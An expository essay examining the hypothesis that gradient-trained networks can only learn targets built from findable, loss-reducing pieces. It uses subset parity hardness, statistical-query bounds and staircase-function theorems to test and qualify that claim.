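# Incremental learnability: must a target be built from simpler pieces that each reduce the loss?

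## The claim and the background it needs

Incremental learnability is a hypothesis about which functions neural networks can learn. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. According to the hypothesis, training finds only solutions made of simpler pieces, each of which reduces the errors and can be found without extraordinary luck. Dmitry Vaintrob proposed this in *The subset parity learning problem* (2025) as a way to understand a classical impossibility result about subset parity, the function that computes whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the input bits is odd or even. Networks can compute this function easily, but ordinary training does not find it.

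### Target, loss, gradient step and circuit

The *target* is the function from inputs to correct outputs that a network should reproduce. For example, a target could take four bits and give one point if the first and second are both 1, and another point if the third and fourth are both 1. The correct output is then 1 for 1101 and 2 for 1111.

The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the target's, and the goal of training is to lower it. A common choice is half the squared error. A network that outputs 0 for every input then has a loss of 0 on the nine inputs where 0 is correct, 1/2 on the six where the answer is 1, and 2 on the single input where the answer is 2. The average over all sixteen inputs is 0.3125. An average over all possible inputs is the *population loss*, which a learner normally has to estimate from a finite training set.

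Suppose the network has two internal units, one that outputs 1 exactly when the first pair is on and one that does the same for the second pair. The final output is a times the first unit plus b times the second, and both weights start at zero. A small increase in either weight lowers the loss at a rate of 5/16 per unit of weight. *Gradient descent* computes this slope for every weight and moves all the weights together in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size of 0.8, one step raises a and b to 0.25 and lowers the loss to about 0.176. Further steps bring both weights towards 1 and the loss towards 0. In practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

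Each of the two internal units, together with the weights running into and out of it, is a *circuit*, a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. A network with only the first circuit at full strength would have a loss of 0.125, and adding the second would bring the loss to zero, so this target can be built from pieces that each reduce the loss. The example is too easy in one respect, because it starts with both units fully formed. In a real run, training has to form them from random weights, and the hard question is whether a half-formed unit lowers the loss enough to give the learner a slope to follow.

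### Representable, identifiable, learnable

People who ask whether a network "can learn" a function may mean any of three things, and much confusion about parity comes from not distinguishing them.

A target is representable if some setting of the weights computes it, which is an easy condition to meet. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input's size. The better-known universal approximation theorem is less useful here. It guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that the number of neurons needed for an arbitrary function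 grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A target is identifiable if some efficient algorithm, of any kind, can work it out from examples. A target can be representable without being identifiable. A learner that always found the best weights for its examples could learn every polynomial-time function, which Abbe and colleagues note is impossible under mild cryptographic assumptions. For example, a cipher is easy to compute with the key, but it is designed so that nobody can recover the key from examples.

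A target is learnable, as the term is used here, if gradient descent reaches it from ordinary starting weights in a reasonable number of steps. Subset parity is identifiable from examples but not learnable in this sense. For inputs of n bits, about 2n random examples are enough to identify the secret subset, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system in time cubic in n. Once the subset is known, a network built by stacking two-bit parities can compute the answer. But by the theorem as Vaintrob states it, if the network size, the number of examples and the number of training steps are all polynomial in n, the chance of training to better than 51% accuracy is exponentially small. The subset has to be secret and random for this to hold, since anyone who knew it in advance could start training from the right weights.

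Another such case, besides parity, is a function that alternates between +1 and −1 over 2ⁿ equal intervals along one input coordinate. A network with n layers can represent it exactly. However, *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent on such a network, from standard starting weights, barely changes the loss in polynomially many steps.

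Vaintrob states the parity theorem too broadly. The stated version covers any polynomial-sized architecture and any batch size, but Abbe and colleagues showed that whether SGD can learn parity depends on the batch size and on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient. Write b for the batch size and ρ for the rounding error. If ρ is below 1/(8b), SGD on a purpose-built network can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, including one that learns parity by solving linear equations. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a learner restricted to *statistical queries*, which are questions about averages over the data answered only up to some error, and no efficient learner of that kind can learn parity. So the claim should be restricted to training in which the gradient behaves like a noisy average. A commenter on the post made the related complaint that Vaintrob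 used "learning algorithm" to mean gradient training, which leads to the confusing statement that some algorithm learns parity but no "learning algorithm" does.

### What Vaintrob claimed

After sketching the proof, Vaintrob offers another way to look at the failure. There is no story in which a learner begins with a crude approximation to parity and refines it, because the parity of a smaller or slightly different subset is uncorrelated with the right answer. From this Vaintrob draws a general condition on any algorithm that training can learn:

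1. One can combine it out of simpler pieces.
2. Each piece is *findable*, in that getting it right "doesn't require exponential luck".
3. Each piece reduces the loss.

The original sentence is hedged. It says that parity "supports the idea" rather than proves it, and that the algorithm must be combinable "in some sense" and "at least in a local sense". The parity post is part of a month-long series, which Vaintrob's *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo* (2025) announced as draft-quality writing that would get some things wrong. In replies to comments on the parity post, Vaintrob reported a lot of supporting evidence from toy models and language models, but was unsure how far the parity proof would extend, because it relies on different parities being uncorrelated and few other problems are so tidy.

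Vaintrob defines neither "in some sense" nor "local". The first leaves open how pieces combine. Their outputs might add up, as in the pair-counting example, or one piece might take another's output as its input. The natural reading of "local" is that a piece has to help only given the pieces the learner already has. This reading is charitable, but the claim would be hard to defend without it, because a circuit that works on another circuit's output is useless until that other circuit exists. Vaintrob planned to tie "findable" to effective dimension, roughly the number of independent constraints that a solution places on the weights. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* (2025), a post from later the same month, concedes that the complexity and accuracy of a set of circuits are not enough to determine whether training will reach them.

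The claim is that the three conditions are necessary, so a target that meets them all but that gradient descent still fails to learn would not be a counterexample. Observations of networks learning in stages fit the claim but don't test it, because they show that training often proceeds this way, not that it must. For example, *The staircase property* (2021) cites experiments in which simple networks trained on real data first fit a linear classifier and then improve on it.

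Vaintrob's conditions apply to an algorithm, but a target is a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Even if no part of the obvious algorithm is useful on its own, a less obvious one may have useful parts, and training may find that one instead. The parity theorem avoids this problem because it covers every network of polynomial size. Arguments about other targets usually examine only the solutions people have thought of.

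### Three readings, from trivial to structural

How much the claim amounts to depends on what one accepts as a piece.

On the trivial reading, a piece is any change in the weights. A run of gradient descent that starts at a high loss and ends at a low one can be divided at the moments when the loss reached a new low. Each stretch between two such moments is then a piece that reduced the loss, by construction. Sampling noise may raise the loss on individual steps, but each stretch still ends at a lower loss than it began. This reading excludes no target, because only a run that got from high loss to low loss without the loss going down would refute it, and no such run exists.

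On the quantitative reading, a learner facing a problem of size n should pass through at most polynomially many stages, reach each stage from the one before in polynomially many steps and examples, and lower the population loss at each stage by a measurable amount, say at least one over some polynomial in n. But any run that succeeds in polynomial time meets this standard, because the entire run can count as a single stage. Ruling this out requires specifying in advance what makes a piece simpler than the whole, either by limiting the steps and examples allowed per stage or by naming a class of simple functions that the pieces must come from.

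Malach and colleagues took the second course, and their result is the closest thing to a theorem behind the claim. They say that a class of simple functions *weakly approximates* a target if some member of the class beats the trivial predictor by at least one over a polynomial. Their main result on gradient descent is that if three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate a target, gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn it either, even when the deep network can represent it exactly. They also proved that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do at least slightly better than the trivial predictor on a class of targets if and only if a polynomial-sized kernel class weakly approximates it. A kernel class here is a list of features that is fixed before anyone sees the labels and that the learner can only combine in weighted sums. In their words, there are essentially no targets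 that are both efficiently learnable and "truly deep".

The two results do support the claim, but only for the first piece, because neither covers what happens after the learner has beaten the trivial predictor. The gradient-descent theorem also assumes exact population gradients and a fixed number of input coordinates, and it allows the three-layer networks to be extremely wide. The kernel result also uses a loose sense of "simple". For a parity on three secret bits out of n, the features can be all of the roughly n³/6 candidate triples, one of which is the answer. The condition then holds, even though no part of that triple helps without the rest. A refutation of the quantitative reading would look similar. It would be a family of targets that gradient descent learns in polynomial time, while the loss stays within noise of its starting value until nearly the whole solution is in place.

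The structural reading is the most demanding, because it requires the pieces to be recognisable sub-computations of the target, as the two pair detectors were. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) defend a related view in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. They analyse a stylised limit of training in which layers learn one after another from very small starting weights, and each layer selects the features of the current representation that correlate best with the labels. They also planted a hierarchy in artificial data. The input is a list of d random numbers, a first level of hidden features is quadratic in the input, and a second-level variable is quadratic in those features and determines the label.

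A method with fixed features works only with the composed function and needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. The layered procedure that Dandi and colleagues used needs somewhat more than d^2.5 in the case they tested, with d between 80 and 140. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is a hundred thousand examples instead of a hundred million. The error dropped at about the number of examples the procedure needed to recover the planted features. They conclude that depth helps with hierarchies in which every intermediate step produces a detectable signal, and that "efficient representation does not by itself imply efficient learning". However, their procedure is a stand-in for ordinary training, and they knew which sub-computations to look for because they had planted them.

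Refuting the structural reading would require a network that learns a target in stages that correspond to no part of the computation. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) come close. *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts that such a network first memorises its training examples and only later forms a general method that represents numbers as angles on a circle. The memorised answers lower the training loss, but they are not components of the method that replaces them. Vaintrob's own expectations are also in tension with the strictest version. The parity post suggests that language models handle complex problems through "training wheels", easier material that leads to general but inefficient solutions. Such training wheels need not be part of the most direct way to compute the answer.

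Failing to recognise a piece is weak evidence that there is none. *Deep learning as program synthesis* borrows a thought experiment in which neuroscientists probe the individual transistors of a video-game chip and find no trace of the program it is running. A fair test needs a target whose sub-computations are already known, and for now most such targets are artificial.

### Two neighbouring claims

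Vaintrob's claim is about whether training has a route to a solution at all. This differs from the view, held by many researchers, that networks prefer simple functions, meaning that when several solutions fit the data equally well, training tends to end up at the simplest. Subset parity is a very simple function by most measures, since a single list of bit positions describes it completely, yet gradient descent cannot reach it. Conversely, a target made of ten thousand unrelated pair detectors would take pages to write down but might still be learnable one detector at a time. An earlier post by Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, had already contrasted the usual argument for simplicity, that simple solutions occupy larger regions of weight space, with the fact that SGD follows the local slope.

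The other related claim is that trained networks contain composed parts. The evidence comes from examining finished networks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads and takes its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. This is good evidence about what training produces, but the finished weights alone do not show whether the eye detector lowered the loss before there was a dog-head detector to use it, or whether the two formed together. Composition also does not guarantee that training can reach a solution. The hand-built parity network consists entirely of small identical parts feeding into one another, and gradient descent does not find it.

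## Subset parity: a target whose partial solutions do not reduce the loss

A four-bit example shows most of the reason gradient descent fails on parity. In this example, the secret subset S contains positions 1, 3 and 4. The *subset parity* of an input is 1 if the number of ones in S is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1011 has three ones in S, so its parity is 1. The input 1110 also has three ones, but only two are in S, so its parity is 0. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, including the empty one, and the learner knows everything about the target except which subset it uses.

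### A nearly right subset is no help

Suppose the learner guesses {1, 3}, which lacks only position 4. The guess gives the right answer when bit 4 is 0 and the wrong answer when bit 4 is 1. That makes eight right answers out of sixteen, the same as tossing a coin. Other guesses do no better:

| Guess | When it is wrong | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | bit 4 is 1 | 8 of 16 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | bit 2 is 1 | 8 of 16 |
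| {1, 2, 3} | bits 2 and 4 differ | 8 of 16 |
| {2} | the whole input has an odd number of ones | 8 of 16 |
| {1, 3, 4} | never | 16 of 16 |

The same thing happens for any n. Two parities disagree exactly when the input has an odd number of ones at the positions in exactly one of the two subsets. If the subsets differ, they disagree on half of all inputs.

With outputs of +1 for even and −1 for odd, the *correlation* of two functions is the average of their product, which is 1 for identical parities and 0 for different ones. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1/2 under the half-squared error. If it outputs *a* times a wrong parity, its loss is (1 + *a*²)/2, which is lowest when *a* is zero.

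Any other function that ignores at least one secret bit is also uncorrelated with the target. Flipping that bit reverses the target but leaves the function unchanged, so the inputs form pairs whose contributions to the correlation cancel. Therefore, no circuit that reads only two of the three secret bits can reduce the loss.

However, a circuit that reads all three secret bits can reduce the loss without computing parity. For example, a unit that answers "odd" when at most one of the bits is on is right on 12 of the 16 inputs, failing only when all three bits are off or all three are on. Its correlation with the target is 1/2, and adding it at half strength lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.375. Units of this kind remain useful for larger subsets. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025), a unit that weighs all k relevant bits equally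 can have a correlation with their parity on the order of 1/√k, or roughly a tenth for fifty bits.

So parity does have a simpler piece that reduces the loss, but not one the learner can find. To build the counting unit, the learner must already give weight to exactly the right bits, and finding those bits was the original problem.

### Finding the subset with algebra

Someone who looks at examples one at a time has a much easier job. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other positions. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Four examples could give:

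- 1100 has parity 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 0110 has parity 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 0011 has parity 0, so s₃ + s₄ = 0
- 1110 has parity 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and last equations together give s₃ = 1. The third then gives s₄ = 1, the second gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The subset is {1, 3, 4}.

Random examples may repeat information, so the learner needs a few more than n. A wrong subset gives the right answer on half of all inputs, so it fits N random examples with probability 2^(−N). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits all N examples is below 2^(n−N). With 2n examples this is below 2^(−n), which for n = 100 means that 200 examples fail to identify the right subset less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. *The subset parity learning problem* attributes this to the 2n examples being linearly independent, which is a slip, since at most n vectors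 of n bits can be independent. The learner only needs n of the 2n examples to be independent. Even a nearly correct subset is right on only half of all inputs, which makes it useless to gradient descent but helps here, because each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets.

Once the subset is known, a network with one hidden layer can compute the answer. Parity depends only on m, the number of secret bits that are on. For the three-bit subset it equals m − 2·max(0, m−1) + 2·max(0, m−2), which is 0, 1, 0, 1 for m = 0, 1, 2, 3. Each term needs one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir state that k + 1 such units are enough for a subset of k bits, with weights of modest size. The hidden layer is necessary, since a perceptron, which has none, can't compute parity. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made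 parity famous by showing this. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) describes their result as a main cause of the scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. Adding a hidden layer lets a network represent parity but doesn't remove the obstacle to learning it.

The algebraic method depends on every label being right. If the last example above had the wrong label, the same four equations would give the subset {2}, which shares no element with the true one. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls the method "extremely brittle to noise". When a random fraction of the labels is wrong, the problem becomes much harder for every known kind of learner. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives an algorithm for that case that takes only slightly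 less than exponential time. It runs in polynomial time if the parity depends only on roughly the first log n · log log n bits.

### What one gradient step contains about the secret

Gradient descent uses the same examples but averages over them. Let h(x) be the target, with values +1 and −1, and p(x) the network's output. For each weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output on input x changes as that weight changes. The slope of the population loss with respect to the weight is the average over all inputs of (p − h)·g, which splits into two parts:

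slope = average of p·g − average of h·g

The average of p·g depends only on the network, so it is the same for every secret subset. The step therefore depends on the secret only through the average of h·g, which is the correlation between the target and g.

The 2ⁿ parities are mutually uncorrelated, so we can treat them as perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of all functions on n bits. That space has 2ⁿ dimensions, so the correlations of g with the parities are all of its coordinates. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squares add up to the squared length of g, which is the average of g². Summing over all the weights shows that the squared signals for all 2ⁿ possible secrets add up to at most G², where G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the whole list of g's.

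The average squared signal is therefore at most G²/2ⁿ, and a typical signal is at most about G·2^(−n/2). A bigger or deeper network may have a larger G, but at any reasonable network size, G is far too small to offset the factor of 2^(−n/2).

For n = 100 and G = 1, the typical signal is at most about 10⁻¹⁵. A learner that estimates the slope from a million examples makes a sampling error of about one over the square root of a million, or 10⁻³, which is a trillion times larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, examples. A larger G doesn't help, because it increases the sampling error in the same proportion.

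Vaintrob compares the learner to a treasure hunter with a button that gives the correct answer, "warmer" or "colder", with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise gives a random one. A commenter calculated that the treasure hunter would need about 2²⁰⁰ presses to tell which answer is correct. The analogy corresponds to a 200-bit parity problem, where the typical signal is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The bound applies to the typical signal, and a few subsets can have a much larger one. With G = 1, up to a million subsets could each have a signal of 10⁻³, and a network designer could choose which million. But there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so the chance that the secret one is among the chosen million is about 10⁻²⁴. More steps help little, because as long as the signal stays below what the learner can detect, the weights move as they would for almost any other secret. At a million subsets per step, a billion steps could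 test at most 10¹⁵ subsets, or a 10⁻¹⁵ fraction of the total.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, stated this as a general bound. They draw the target at random from a set H of possible targets and ask how much the gradient at a fixed setting of the weights varies with the choice. If all the targets in H are mutually uncorrelated and have an average square of at most 1, then

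variance of the gradient ≤ G²/|H|

where |H| is the number of targets, 2ⁿ for parity. They proved it for the squared loss and, when the labels are +1 and −1, for classification losses that depend on the product of output and label and never change faster than that product does.

They also trained a network on random parities of increasing length n. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times more than parity requires. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at about n = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The typical signal at n = 30 is about 3·10⁻⁵ for G = 1, so in practice training fails even when the signal is much larger than in the 100-bit example.

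### Statistical queries and their dimension

The argument so far relies only on the learner getting its information from averages, not on its following the slope downhill. Michael Kearns had already defined such learners, which are limited to *statistical queries*. A query is a function q(x, y) of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and the answer is the average of q over the population, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. Each query may depend on earlier answers. An approximate slope of the population loss is the answer to such a query, so gradient descent on averaged data is a special case.

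In the paper that introduced the model, Kearns proved that any such learner needs exponentially many queries for some parities. Avrim Blum and colleagues generalised the result in 1994 with the *statistical query dimension*. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines it as the largest number d such that the class of possible targets contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. The parities are all uncorrelated, so their dimension is 2ⁿ. A learner with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, which is about 6·10²³ for 100 bits and a tolerance of 10⁻³. Each training step of a network with a billion weights is effectively equivalent to a billion queries, so the network would need more than 10¹⁴ steps.

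The budget argument explains this too. Because the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it needs only queries of the form g(x)·y, which measure how well g correlates with the target. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) notes that two of these can replace any general query in this setting. Since the candidates are uncorrelated with one another, only about 1/τ² of them can have a correlation above τ with g. An answer of zero therefore eliminates only about a million of the 10³⁰ candidates.

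The result of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman shows that label noise is not the essential difficulty. Their algorithm learns short parities from noisy labels, but no efficient statistical-query learner can learn the same parities, even when every label is right. The algorithm tolerates wrong labels because it has access to individual examples, while a statistical-query learner has only averages.

A high dimension guarantees only that some targets in a class are hard. Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with a class that mixes the 2ⁿ parities with about 2^(n²) functions that copy the first input bit on all but n inputs. The dimension is still at least 2ⁿ, but a randomly drawn target is almost certainly one of the easy ones. They therefore use *cross-predictability* instead, the average squared correlation between two independently drawn targets. It is 2^(−n) for parity and close to 1 for the mixed class.

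### The theorem with its conditions

Abbe and Sandon's theorem on parity allows any network of polynomial size and any starting weights, provided that nobody chose the weights with knowledge of the secret. Training uses the gradient averaged over all inputs, with a little random noise added at each step. The conditions are:

- fewer than 2^(n/10) steps
- a learning rate of at most 2^(n/10)
- noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10)
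- a cap of 2^(n/10) on the size of the derivatives

Under these conditions, for all sufficiently large n, training fails to predict a random parity with accuracy 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). At n = 1,000, the conditions would allow about 10³⁰ steps and noise with a variance as small as 10⁻³⁰. Adding noise that small to the labels would not affect the algebraic method, since rounding would remove it.

Each condition rules out a way the network could still learn the target. A network of unlimited size could contain a ready-made section for every possible secret, and with unlimited time the weights could reach the answer by chance. A huge learning rate or huge derivatives could magnify the tiny signal. Without noise, a designer could start parts of the network at local maxima of the loss, so that even an exponentially small push would grow.

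Vaintrob's wording, already too broad about batch size, also allows any initialization. That is correct for noisy averages, but SGD on single examples can learn parity in polynomially many steps from a starting network that Abbe and Sandon constructed for the purpose. This also exposes a gap in the comparison between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³. Sampling error comes from real labeled examples, so it contains information about the secret, and a learner that records each gradient precisely enough may be able to extract it. The comparison is decisive only if rounding or added noise destroys that information, as it does under the large-batch condition of Abbe and colleagues. Later in the post, Vaintrob correctly says that the proof used only the facts that the learner has some noise and that its updates depend on averages over the inputs.

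The theorem needs a random subset, but standard networks also fail on particular, known parities, including the parity of all n bits. Shoshani and Shamir explained this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random Gaussian starting weights and small random perturbations at each step. They showed that the squared correlation between a parity of k bits and a simple threshold unit with random weights is on average below 6·e^(−k/4). The counting unit has a much higher correlation, but very few settings of the weights produce it. The loss therefore has almost no slope, and the weights drift at random.

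Shoshani and Shamir's theorem uses a loss that rewards correlation with the target. Its constants are so large that, for a thousand hidden units, 2,000 input bits, a noise level of 0.1 and a million steps, it applies only to parities of more than about 1,800 bits, although experiments show failure at around thirty bits. The theorem also depends on standard units and starting weights. In earlier work by Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera, which Shoshani and Shamir cite, networks with a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights made measurable progress on parity.

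### From parity to a general claim

The parity result supports the claim that every learnable target consists of findable pieces that each reduce the loss, but doesn't prove it. Parity lacks such pieces, and gradient descent on noisy averages fails to learn it, as the claim predicts. If training had succeeded, it would have seriously undermined the claim. But a theorem about one family of targets can't rule out that gradient descent learns some other target that also lacks such pieces.

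Extending the parity result to the general claim requires a further premise, that the gradient contains no usable information about the target whenever no findable piece would reduce the loss. Much of this premise is already established for learners that see only noisy averages, because they can make progress only through correlations that stand out from the noise, whatever the target. The targets don't have to be perfectly uncorrelated either, though Vaintrob worried in the comments that the proof depended on this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that for N candidates with pairwise correlations of at most c, the average squared signal is at most (1/N + c) times the squared length of g. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) goes further by defining a version of the dimension that captures how hard any statistical problem is for statistical-query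 learners.

These results don't show that whatever reduces the loss must be simpler than the target. Whenever the gradient has a detectable signal, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so the learner can find something that reduces it. But that could be a weak version of the whole solution rather than a piece of it. Parities over a few bits raise this difficulty because their signal is weak but not exponentially weak, and no smaller subset of the bits has a signal of its own.

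The premise also has to hold again after each piece is learned. Consider a target that copies bit 1 when bit 2 is 0 and gives a secret parity of the remaining bits when bit 2 is 1. A network that always copies bit 1 is right three quarters of the time. Training could find that solution easily but would then get stuck, as it does on plain parity. Bounds on how hard it is to beat chance don't capture this difficulty, because a learner can beat chance on this target at once. One would have to apply the argument to the rest of the target after every stage, when the weights are no longer random. That is technically difficult even for parity. Shoshani and Shamir chose their loss and Gaussian perturbations partly to keep the weights symmetrically distributed throughout training, since their bound holds only for symmetric distributions.

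The general claim is about individual targets, but the budget argument is about a large set of them. To close this gap, Abbe and Sandon conjecture that if a fixed target's average squared correlation with a randomly initialised network shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, then polynomially many steps of gradient descent or SGD from such a start will fail, even without added noise. A proof would extend the parity result to every target that random networks don't already resemble slightly, but it would still apply only to the first piece.

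### Is parity a freak case?

Vaintrob cautiously concluded that if training language models involves reasoning of the same kind as parity, the algorithms they learn are probably not the best possible. A commenter called this condition a crux, saying that parity felt "pathological in some sense" but that it would not be surprising to find similar problems in real training data. Vaintrob agreed that the question was important but was unsure of the answer. Most of the specific discoveries about human thinking involve highly parallel processes, Vaintrob wrote, which counts against the comparison with parity. But the brain may also run complicated sequential processes that "don't return partial outputs", and a language model that reconstructs those would face something like parity. In a footnote to the post, Vaintrob conceded that modern machine learning may not require solving long parity-like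 problems at all.

Parity is not the only target with this property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of the inputs. The bound is exponentially small in the number of inputs and in the size of the hidden weights. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to any class of targets that are almost pairwise independent, meaning that a typical target's value on one input gives almost no information about its value on another. But these families all behave rather like ciphers, in that a slightly wrong key gives a completely wrong answer. In most tasks people train networks to do, a partly correct solution still helps, as when a dog detector that looks only for snouts is right much more often than chance.

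The problem is more likely to arise in sequential reasoning. One wrong step can ruin a long calculation, and the final answer doesn't show how many of the other steps were correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task of this kind. Each input was a set of k small images of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. Judging one line is easy, yet as k grew, a network trained only on the final label stopped making progress, while one that also received a label for each line learned much faster. So a task can resemble parity even if every step in it is simple. The difficulty depends on whether the training data provide a signal for each step. Written explanations and worked solutions often do, so the worry is weaker for language models than for a network trained only on questions and final answers.

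Even where the comparison with parity holds, it applies only to what a model can learn from weight updates on that task. A language model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks can read a list of examples, recognise the puzzle and solve the equations. Vaintrob makes this point in the post so that readers don't conclude that language models must be bad at mathematics.

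## Staircase functions and leaps: an exact version of learning piece by piece

A network can learn pair detectors one at a time, but it can't learn a long parity at all. Many targets fall in between, with some pieces that reduce the loss and some gaps where nothing does. For targets that depend on a few bits out of many, a series of theorems since 2021 relates the size of these gaps to the time SGD needs.

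### Every function of bits is a sum of products

Each bit is −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, because each bit that is on flips the sign once. Since different parities are uncorrelated, every function of d bits is a weighted sum of these products, including the empty product, 1. Each weight is the correlation between the function and that product. For example, the detector that outputs 1 when the first two bits are both on equals (1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)/4.

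By Pythagoras's theorem, the average squared difference between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. This makes it easy to compare the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with the lone product x₁x₂x₃. The table gives the lowest squared error (without the factor of one half) that a network can reach if it uses only certain bits:

| Bits used | Loss on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Loss on x₁x₂x₃ |
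|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

The longer target is harder to write down, but the loss falls as the network learns each bit. The order matters because every term contains x₁, so a network that used only bits 2 and 3 would still have a loss of 3.

### The first bit creates a slope for the second

The table shows that partial solutions help, but gradient descent also needs a slope that leads to them. A single neuron, for example, has output a·σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), where σ is a smooth activation function and all the weights w start close to zero. The target affects the slope on w₂ only through its correlation with a·σ′·x₂, where σ′ is the derivative of σ at the neuron's current input. While the weights are tiny, σ′ is nearly constant, so the slope depends on the target's correlation with x₂, which is zero because the target has no x₂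 term. The target's correlation with x₁ is 1, so w₁ grows while w₂ and w₃ stay where they are.

Once w₁ is nonzero, σ′ varies with x₁. To first order, it equals σ′(0) + σ″(0)·w₁x₁, and multiplying by x₂ gives a part proportional to w₁·x₁x₂. This part correlates with the target's second term, so w₂ now has a slope proportional to w₁. By the same reasoning, the third term gives w₃ a slope proportional to w₁w₂.

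With all the constants set to 1 and the network's own output ignored, the three weights after a short time t are roughly t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. At t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. The bits become active one after another, and these formulas do not depend on the number of irrelevant inputs.

For the lone product x₁x₂x₃, the slope on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights. Typical starting weights are about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 for 100 inputs, so the initial slope is about 0.01, compared with 1 for the staircase. If the weights started at exactly zero, they would never move.

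### Staircases and merged staircases

*The staircase property* introduced the first general definition. A target has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more bits in its sum, the sum also contains that product with exactly one bit removed. The paper's theorem guarantees that such targets can be learned in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and a bound on how large or small the terms' weights are. The theorem applies to an unusual network with sparse random connections and neurons that square their input, trained one neuron at a time.

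On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a neuron that receives only x₂ and a constant learns nothing, because x₂ alone doesn't reduce the loss. A neuron that receives x₁ learns to output it. The remaining error is then x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and a later neuron that receives both x₁ and x₂ learns their product. It can do this by squaring, since x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 for bits of ±1. This matches the structural reading of Vaintrob's claim exactly, because each piece is a recognisable part of the target and is computed by its own neuron. However, the sparse connections were chosen to help, as they ensure that no neuron has more than two active inputs.

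The same work tested an ordinary five-layer ReLU network, trained by SGD on 30 input bits. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, but with the same settings it made no progress on the product of the ten bits alone.

The original definition is stricter than it needs to be. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ contains no product of three bits, but its single-bit terms already reveal all four relevant inputs. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) therefore requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The target above meets this condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ do not.

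They described the merged staircase as "necessary and nearly sufficient" for learning, which holds in a particular setting. The network has two layers and many neurons, each contributing a small share of the output. Training uses each example once, and the number of examples may grow only in proportion to d. The target depends on a fixed number of bits as d grows.

*Necessary* means that without the property, the error stays above some positive constant in the limit of large d, whatever the learning rates and regularisation. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to w₃, and the slope with respect to w₃ is proportional to w₂. Both weights start at values that shrink to zero as d grows, so in the limit neither ever moves.

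*Nearly sufficient* means that if one fixes which products the target contains and draws their weights at random, SGD can learn the resulting target with probability 1. The exceptions arise from symmetry. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if one swaps bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4. In the limiting dynamics, every neuron therefore gives equal weight to bits 1 and 2. The network then correlates equally with x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, but the target contains only the first, so some error always remains.

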